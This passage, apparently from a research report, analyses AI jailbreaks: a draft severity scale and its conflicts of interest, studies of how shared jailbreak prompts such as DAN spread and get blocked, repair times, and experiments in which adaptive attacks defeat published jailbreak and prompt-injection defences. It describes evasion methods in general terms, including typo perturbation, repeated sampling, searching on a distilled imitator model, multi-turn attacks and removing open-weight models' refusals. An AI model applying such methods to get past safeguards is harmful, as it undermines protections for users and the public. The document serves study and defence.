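During the dispute, the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

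Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
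3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

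One of Anthropic's worked examples concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw, the capability gain is 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique may be. The rating is higher in two other versions of the example, where a model finds the same flaw in December 2021, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then.

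The Amazon technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But a small disagreement about capability gain could lead to a large disagreement about severity. An assessor who thought the exploit code gave attackers even a slight advantage would score the capability gain at 1, and then the other three axes would count. The technique worked on several flaws, the request was simple (although the researchers had to do some work by hand), and anyone could learn about it after the news coverage.

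The scale is designed to help developers decide what to fix first, so it makes sense to consider who knows about a technique. This makes the scale less suitable for measuring robustness. A jailbreak would score higher on discoverability after a newspaper described it, even though the safeguards would be no weaker. A technique found through a confidential bounty scores low on discoverability because participants must keep it secret.

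### Who writes the scale

Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it is helping to write the scale for rating jailbreaks, including those of its own models. In June it argued that the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and under the draft scale that alone is enough to put a jailbreak at the lowest level. Working with partners doesn't remove the conflict, because several of them also develop AI models or sell access to them.

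On the other hand, developers know more than anyone else about their models and safeguards, and governments had no agreed scale of their own. The rule against lowering a score limits how far an assessor can play down a finding. The partners include Amazon, whose report started the case. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable even if it suits Anthropic, because help that everyone already has can't make attackers much more dangerous.

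A bigger problem is that developers can change what counts as an existing tool. Suppose five companies each release a model with weak safeguards. Each company can point out that attackers could get the same help from the other four, so a jailbreak of any one model has a capability gain of 0. Together, the five models might make attackers more dangerous, but the scale would rate every jailbreak as informational. An assessor could guard against this by comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed date, or by reporting the total help available to attackers alongside each score.

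0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and is based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. A technique scores higher on 0DIN's scale if it works on many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's scale lowers the score if many companies' models can provide the same help. A company that could choose between the two scales after learning about a jailbreak could make it look more or less serious.

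It would help if two teams independent of the developer scored the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's results, and published the score for each axis. Who wrote the rules would matter less if the teams usually agreed. If they often disagreed about capability gain, a government would know not to base a recall on that score alone.

### Changes after the return

Anthropic opened a new programme on HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. In late July, FAR.AI's leaderboard test, which used mostly public techniques, found no universal jailbreak of the model.

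At launch, Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut these handovers by about 85 per cent in its tests, mainly so that people could ask everyday questions about health and biology. A jailbreak test from June therefore no longer describes the system customers use. Some requests no longer need a jailbreak, and a new test would have to check whether any dangerous requests have also become easier to get answered.

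The cybersecurity rules changed even more when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its new cybersecurity safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. According to Anthropic, the safeguards also block exploit development and produce 60 per cent fewer false alarms than before. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would therefore no longer count as a jailbreak, although the exploit demonstration still would.

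Anthropic has also changed how it describes its results. In June, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. These claims aren't equivalent, because severity on the draft scale depends partly on how many people could obtain the technique. A universal jailbreak known only to a trusted tester might fall below the critical level, so readers can't tell from the September statement alone whether anyone had found one.

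## How working prompts spread and how quickly they are blocked

The request that Amazon's researchers made to Fable 5 became famous within days because a government reacted to it. Most jailbreaks spread more quietly. Someone finds a prompt that works and either keeps it private or posts it. Once it is posted, other people can copy and reword it without the skill or time it took to find. By the time the developer notices and blocks it, there may be a new model to try it on.

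### The first year of ChatGPT jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The title comes from DAN, an early prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

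Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To see how prompts were copied and varied, Shen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of wording. This gave 131 families, most of them very small:

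| | Small families, with fewer than nine prompts | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all families | 91% | 9% |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time from first to last prompt | 42 days | 208 days |

These times show how long people kept posting new versions, not how long the prompts worked. They are too short for some families, because people were still posting new prompts in two of the large ones in the second half of December 2023, just before the collection ended.

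Tests by Shen and colleagues give little support to their plausible suggestion that effective prompts spread and ineffective ones vanish. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families succeeded in 68.5 per cent of attempts, and a sample of the other prompts succeeded in 64.4 per cent. A developer that blocked only the popular prompts would have left many others that worked nearly as well.

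Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. But one family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

The figure of 1,405 probably overstates the number of reusable techniques. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed a version of the same data by hand and found that only about a third of the distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks were universal. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one kind of explicit content.

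### When the old prompts stopped working

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. They repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of attempts that got an answer:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families | Sample of other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
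| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because the forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material, most of which the model answered even without a jailbreak. The March version answered 5.3 per cent of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7 per cent with one.

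By November, OpenAI had stopped most people who pasted in an old jailbreak prompt, and a user did worse with a jailbreak than without one. When the researchers attached the blocked prompts to a harmless question such as 1 + 1, the model still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have reacted to the wording of the prompts rather than the danger of the questions. It was also easy to get around. The best prompt from the large families succeeded in 47.7 per cent of attempts as written, but in 77.8 per cent after the researchers introduced typing errors into 5 per cent of its words. Three prompts from the other families still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time unchanged.

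### Field studies since 2023

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198, of which 43 per cent came from Discord. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested these versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0 per cent of attempts produced clearly harmful content.

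This is far below the 2023 rates, but the tests were very different. The rewriting included translations and encodings that may have stopped some prompts from working. The researchers also classed 44.9 per cent of the replies as ambiguous or only partly compliant. If one in twenty of those was harmful, the success rate would double. If each version of a prompt had an independent 2 per cent chance of working, someone who tried all 71 would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

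Newer models didn't always resist these prompts better. The rate fell from 1.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5, but rose from 1.3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 per cent for the two Claude 4 models. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would show how long prompts keep working, but so far they have reported only one round.

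Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analysed data from 2.2 million chatbot conversations instead of posted prompts. They found that attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary messages, even among people at hacking events. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period to show changes over time, replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, while users' messages barely changed. The researchers attribute the drop in toxicity to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

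Their definition of a jailbreak is a weak point. They counted a success whenever an automated tool scored both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This includes many crude conversations that involve no jailbreak and misses a polite, accurate answer about nerve agents. They also saw an improvement in June 2023, although Shen and colleagues' prompts worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one. The definition may explain this difference, because a model can become less offensive without refusing more forbidden questions.

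Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a fairly low level of sophistication, and they worry that academics could change this by publishing more complex attacks. The worry is reasonable because people can paste in a prompt without understanding why it works.

### Prompts that people keep to themselves

The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that AI companies won't close the loophole before they can use it. The Discord users who asked each other to keep quiet were doing the same on a small scale.

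Some people who find jailbreaks would report them if they had a good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Researchers can report through bounty programmes, but these often require them to keep their findings secret permanently. According to El Destape's *Escándalo en Silicon Valley*, an Argentine news report, Pliny started publishing jailbreaks openly after several companies had ignored private reports. If that's right, the companies lost some advance warning they could have had.

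Secrecy biases every study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, because researchers can collect only the prompts that people post or leak. People who post a prompt are willing to risk having it blocked. The prompts that people guard most carefully probably last longer than public ones, because a developer has to find them in its own traffic.

### Trying old prompts on a new model

When a new model is released, people can try every jailbreak they have saved from earlier ones. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps a catalogue of them and tests them on each new model at launch. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

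Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. But he also writes that 0DIN had run its catalogue before the suspension, and that he expects the count to rise as researchers try their own techniques. Successes with new techniques would matter to Anthropic, but they shouldn't be compared with the 130 and the 91, which count old techniques.

The fall is large enough that Fable 5 was very probably harder to break with known prompts. It's less clear how much harder:

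- Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so nobody can turn the counts into success rates.
- A jailbreak gets into the catalogue by working on some earlier model. As with OpenAI's fixed attack set for Astra, this favours the newest model in the comparison.
- Fable 5 had a much wider safety margin than earlier Claude models, so it would have blocked some old prompts along with many harmless requests.
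- When Fable 5's classifiers were triggered, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Hall doesn't say whether 0DIN checked which model had written the successful answers.

0DIN also has a product to sell. Hall uses the post to promote its scanner, which tests models against known attacks, and to argue that such testing matters more than a single famous jailbreak. But the low count for Fable 5 helps Anthropic's reputation more than 0DIN's sales.

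Whether an old prompt works on a new model depends partly on how similar the two models are. Angell and colleagues measured this similarity across their 20 open-weight models using 10,000 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and checked how closely pairs of models agreed on these neighbours. When two models agreed closely, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some pairs that agreed much less also shared jailbreaks, so similarity isn't the only cause.

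The researchers then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks found on the imitator became more effective on the original. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also means that an attacker could do most of the searching on a private imitator, while the original's developer saw only harmless questions. The experiment covered three pairs of open models without separate classifiers, so an attacker could benefit much less against a system like Fable 5.

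Field evidence is mixed on whether prompts that work on one model also work on others. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested prompts written mostly for ChatGPT, and the best succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts on Google's PaLM 2. Two years later, Gasmi and colleagues found only limited transfer between commercial models. In the Fable 5 case, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon saw the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including its own. That may only mean the other models were never supposed to refuse the request.

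### Training a filter from one example

Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak is quick, but as the GPT-3.5 results show, people can get round the block by changing a few words. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way to block a whole type of attack after seeing it succeed once:

1. Take one successful example of each type of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at other harmful requests.
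3. Train a filter on the imitations, together with harmless messages.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many messages as before.

They tried this with six types of jailbreak on three models. The attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types, and more than 15-fold for variants the filter hadn't seen, such as the same trick with a different code. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, about 12 per cent succeeded when the filter learned from the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it learned from the full set.

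Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody redesigned attacks in response to the new filter. They also say that a fast repair is good enough only if the developer discovers the jailbreak early and deploys the filter quickly, and if no single failure can do great harm. It also helps if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, because this may expose it before someone uses it for anything serious.

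Filters miss more jailbreaks as prompts change. Piet and colleagues built a timeline of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023 and trained a filter on the first month. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. They also retrained the filter every week, using its own classifications instead of human labels. With one false alarm per thousand harmless messages, the retrained filter missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2 per cent for the filter that was never retrained.

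Real traffic would probably be harder to filter. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the timeline came from only 76 prompts on one website. Piet and colleagues sampled these prompts according to users' votes and combined them with different harmful requests, so the same few prompts appeared repeatedly. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter.

A filter trained on its own verdicts can't be expected to recognise a completely new attack, so the team built a second system to catch those. When a model gives a harmful answer, this system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests, one at a time. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. At the same false alarm rate, it missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 per cent for the retrained filter, but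 it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the filter had missed. Because it tests what a prompt does, it could in principle catch an unpublished jailbreak, provided the developer's tools recognised the first harmful answer.

### How long repairs take

Developers disclose little about how quickly they block jailbreaks in their products. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 between rounds of UK AISI testing but didn't publish how long each repair took. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 nineteen days after Amazon's report reached US officials. The model was offline for most of that time, and outsiders don't know when Anthropic first heard about the jailbreak technique.

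The DAN family appeared on 8 January 2023. Similar prompts still worked on the June version of GPT-3.5, five months later, but mostly failed on the November version, ten months later. OpenAI's repair therefore took between about five and ten months to reach the versions that Shen and colleagues tested, although OpenAI may have blocked some individual prompts sooner.

A company may decide not to repair a loophole. LayerX, a security company, found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. The Spokesman-Review reported that LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier and the loophole was still open. Closing it might also stop people who really were testing their own networks, so a long repair time can be partly deliberate.

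Much better figures exist for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix and publishes the dates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI is changing research on software flaws, examined 1,417 of the initiative's reports. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline probably explains much of that timing.

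Developers could fix jailbreaks much faster, at least when a filter is enough. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals may be months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a developer can update a separate filter far more often. To show how fast they are, developers could publish when they learned of each jailbreak, when their fix took effect, and whether reworded versions still worked a month later.

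### A fix on day 3 or day 10

A few days can make a big difference while a prompt is spreading. Suppose ten people use a new jailbreak on the first day, and the number of users doubles every day until the developer blocks it. Counting one person's use on one day as a user-day:

| Fix takes effect | Users on the last day | Total user-days |
|---|---|---|
| End of day 3 | 40 | 70 |
| End of day 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 |

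The later fix comes seven days after the earlier one and allows about 146 times as much use.

Suppose instead that the fix on day 3 stops only nine users in ten, because the rest find a rewording that works, and the reworded prompt spreads just as quickly. There are 8 users on day 4 instead of 80, but by day 10 there are 512, and the total has reached 1,086 user-days. When use doubles daily, blocking 90 per cent of it delays the spread by only a little over three days. A filter that also catches rewordings, like the one Peng and colleagues trained, would be much more valuable than an equally fast fix that misses them.

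The number of people using a real prompt can't keep doubling for long, because few interested people are left, and most of the prompt families in Shen and colleagues' data never spread beyond a couple of accounts. For someone who tells nobody about a prompt, a fix on day 10 instead of day 3 allows ten days of use instead of three, a much smaller difference than when the number of users keeps doubling. That person may also have the most harmful plans, and the developer is less likely to have a fix ready by day 3 without a public post to alert it.

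### Older models still on sale

Even a good fix may not reach every model a company sells. Businesses build software around a particular version and don't want it to change, so developers often keep dated versions available. Shen and colleagues used such versions so that others could repeat their tests. But better refusal training in a new version doesn't protect customers who still use the old one, or stop someone from going back to the old one because a saved prompt still works there.

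A developer can put an updated filter in front of all its models, old and new, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it has. Fable 5 handed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, on which 91 of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks had worked. Anthropic's design makes sense if Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to give the most dangerous help, but it doesn't prevent jailbreaks of Opus 4.8.

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The Spokesman-Review's article describes a standalone method that removes such a model's refusals with very little effort, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak prompt.

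## Experiments on attackers who adapt to the defence

After a launch, more people attack a model, make more attempts, learn from its refusals and use it in settings no tester tried. These changes happen together, so the record of a launch can't show which one defeated the safeguards. Experiments can come closer to identifying the cause by keeping the defence the same and changing the attacker. Researchers usually take a defence that did well against a fixed set of attacks and test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

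### Lessons from image classifiers

The best-known early experiments were on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make one mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Most attacks find these changes using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes unintentionally. This stopped the usual attacks, but images that fooled the classifier were still as easy to make by other methods. Using such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's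 designers had set for the attacker.

One of the other two defences held up fairly well. Its designers had trained the classifier on attacks that they continually optimised against it, and it labelled 47 per cent of pictures correctly under attack. Strong adaptive attacks therefore don't break every defence, and a defence that survives one has passed a meaningful test.

Designers then began running adaptive tests themselves, but these were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen defences, all of which their designers had tried to test against adaptive attackers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks have to be tailored to each defence.

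### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

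The other ten defences target prompt injection. The attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Data Sentinel reported that its detector missed almost no attacks, but the team bypassed it every time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from the published 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

The team tested the remaining seven on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Spotlighting marks the text that the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The table compares one standard attack text with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario:

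| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
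| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text failed on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence. Anyone who used it to test a new defence on that model would have recorded a perfect score, even if the defence did nothing.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 89 per cent of scenarios against six of the seven defences. PIGuard did best, but with it the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

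Only two of the defences were built to stop jailbreaks, so these results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the headline suggests. Neither of those two defences resembles the layered safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks on a small Qwen model, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Half of those is 20 cases, which would be under 5 per cent of the full set if the adaptive attacks failed on all the others.

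*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes another test of Circuit Breakers, in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100 per cent. They made only three changes to an attack that the defence's designers had used. But this attack alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so someone who can only type messages can't use it.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several jailbreak defences against attackers who know how the defences work. It calls this a harder test than the original ones, "not a correction" of them, which seems fair. A designer who reports that 2 per cent of a particular set of attacks succeed may be right about those attacks, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate for others.

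### More attempts

An adaptive attacker may do better than a fixed test because of more attempts, feedback from the defence, variety among attackers, or conditions the test never covered. The table above can't separate these causes, partly because the fixed text got one attempt per scenario and the search got up to 800.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes and colleagues best isolates the effect of the number of attempts, because its random changes to the prompt took no account of earlier refusals. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rose by 77 percentage points with more attempts, so repetition alone can produce a gap as large as most of those in the table.

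The search by Nasr and colleagues needed far fewer attempts. In the scenarios where it succeeded, it took a median of 13 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 110 on GPT-5 Mini with MELON. Most searches gained little after 100 to 200 attempts. The researchers expect several independent searches to do better than one long one, but that would increase the variety of attempts as well as their number.

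### Feedback from the defence

Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by giving two groups of attackers the same number of attempts and showing only one group its results along the way, but none of these experiments did this.

The closest comparison involves the defence MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. The attack search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it had no information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent when it had full details. The difference of 19 percentage points is an estimate of how much knowing the design helps an attacker. It doesn't measure the effect of feedback, because the search had access to the results of its attempts in both cases. Results also varied a lot between runs, so another pair of runs might give a noticeably different gap.

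Attacks on the defence Data Sentinel give some evidence that feedback helps attackers. The attacking model's first attempts were simple and failed. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly improved on them until it found one that exploited details of the defence. Random repetition wouldn't normally produce such a sudden improvement, but the attacker was also making more attempts as it trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from feedback.

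### Variety among attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents protected by five of the defences. Participants weren't told whether a defence was present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge, but their tables show success rates of 0.0 per cent for some models. This may be due to rounding, or because the contest's scoring also required the agent to finish the user's task.

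People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 attempts each | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The best individual broke only about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two individuals broke fewer than the search. The group did much better because at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This is good evidence that a developer who hires one excellent tester will miss things that a crowd would find. But the crowd made more attempts, and the search had only one run at each scenario, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

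*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out a measure that counts a request as jailbroken if any of several kinds of attack works. This could help show how much attackers gain by varying their technique. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and that repeating one technique jailbreaks 30 of them while trying ten techniques once each jailbreaks 60. The number of attempts is the same, so the extra 30 are due to variety.

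The contest's success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. Participants attacked the same scenarios with and without each defence, and in 17 of the paper's 30 comparisons the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3 per cent without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and they may also have taken attacks that worked in one challenge and reused them in another. MELON was the main exception, with a lower success rate in five of its six comparisons.

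*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared people with automated attacks on four jailbreak defences. Experienced red-teamers had 30 minutes per request to break a defence through an ordinary chat window, and up to three of them worked on each of 240 harmful requests. The researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and people succeeded on between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than the six attacks combined. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4 per cent of requests. Its designers had reported 0 per cent for automated attacks, though in a different set-up.

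CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer who used automated tests to choose between them would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

These results don't show that people are better than programs at the same task, because the automated attacks sent one message each, whereas people could hold a conversation. Of the people's successful HarmBench attacks, 91.6 per cent took more than one turn. A program that could also hold a conversation might have done as well. Li and colleagues list this and other differences, and warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

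The same paper has somewhat cleaner evidence on the effect of varying the attacks, from tests on a model trained to forget hazardous biology. People beat the best single automated attack by 39.6 points and all six automated attacks combined by 25.6, so using all six instead of the best one added 14 points. That gain doesn't depend on any difference between people and programs, although six attacks also make more attempts than one.

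Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, and tested representative defences against nine attacks on two small models. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the attack and the model. A designer who tests only two or three attacks may therefore happen to choose ones that the defence handles well and miss others that defeat it.

### Conditions the test never covered

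A safeguard can also fail because customers use the model in a setting that testers didn't try. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated this cause better than any of the other experiments isolate theirs. They changed only the system prompt and kept the model and the attack text the same. None of the new prompts was about safety, and five gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted.

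The researchers used three methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on seven open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same jailbreaks to the models under each personality. In the most extreme case, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2 to 58 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 54 to 2 per cent under one of the personalities. Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests failed in every state.

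At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This is about what we should expect if the default state were as vulnerable as each of the five personalities, because one of the personalities would then have the highest rate five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of 21 cases. The size of the changes is much better evidence than this count that a test in one state is a poor guide to the others.

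No personality was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious one caused the 56-point rise on Llama 2 7B, but it raised the rate by 4 points with one of the other two attack methods and did not raise it with the other. The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, using one model and one attack method. The attack's default success rate was 14 per cent. It rose to 64 per cent when the model played a philosophy tutor and fell to 4 per cent when it played a performance engineer.

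Park and colleagues suggest reporting how stable a success rate is alongside the rate itself. Their indicator is

1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rate across states)

with rates written as fractions. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B look alike in the default state, where one attack method succeeded 88 and 90 per cent of the time. Their indicators are 0.88 and 0.62, because the second model did much better under some personalities. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, though. Vicuna 7B scored 0.98 because the attack worked at least 94 per cent of the time in every state.

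The models tested were small and mostly old, and had no separate classifiers. Large models with more safeguards might be steadier. But businesses write their own system prompts for the models they buy, so a developer can't test every configuration its customers will create.

Tests also often leave out longer conversations. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) followed each jailbreak attempt with ten unrelated harmful questions. On average across 15 models, 9 to 12 per cent of the benchmark's questions got an answer only in this second round. But each question came up about ten times in that round, so some of the gain probably comes from asking more often.

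Safeguards can fail in more places when a model acts as an agent. Mia and colleagues found that a filter could block an agent's harmful final answer while the agent's plans, memory or tool use remained unsafe. A test that examined only final answers would count this as a success for the defence.

### Unrealistic access and missing bans

Developers can fairly object that these experiments give attackers too much access and computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, and their attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. Chat products normally hide both. The researchers also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether attackers could break each defence rather than how hard it would be. In their view, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day.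 A developer might still be pleased with such a defence if few of the attackers the developer worries about could afford the cluster.

The objection therefore applies to the exact rates. A 98 per cent success rate against RPO doesn't mean that an ordinary user would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

The original near-zero results still don't hold, because people with much less access also broke defences. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' experiment saw only a chat window, and their successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Two of the six automated attacks had full access to the model's internals, yet people did better than all six combined. Athalye and colleagues had treated a similar pattern as a warning sign. An attacker who can see more should do at least as well as one who sees less, so if the one who sees less does better, the more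 privileged attack is probably weak.

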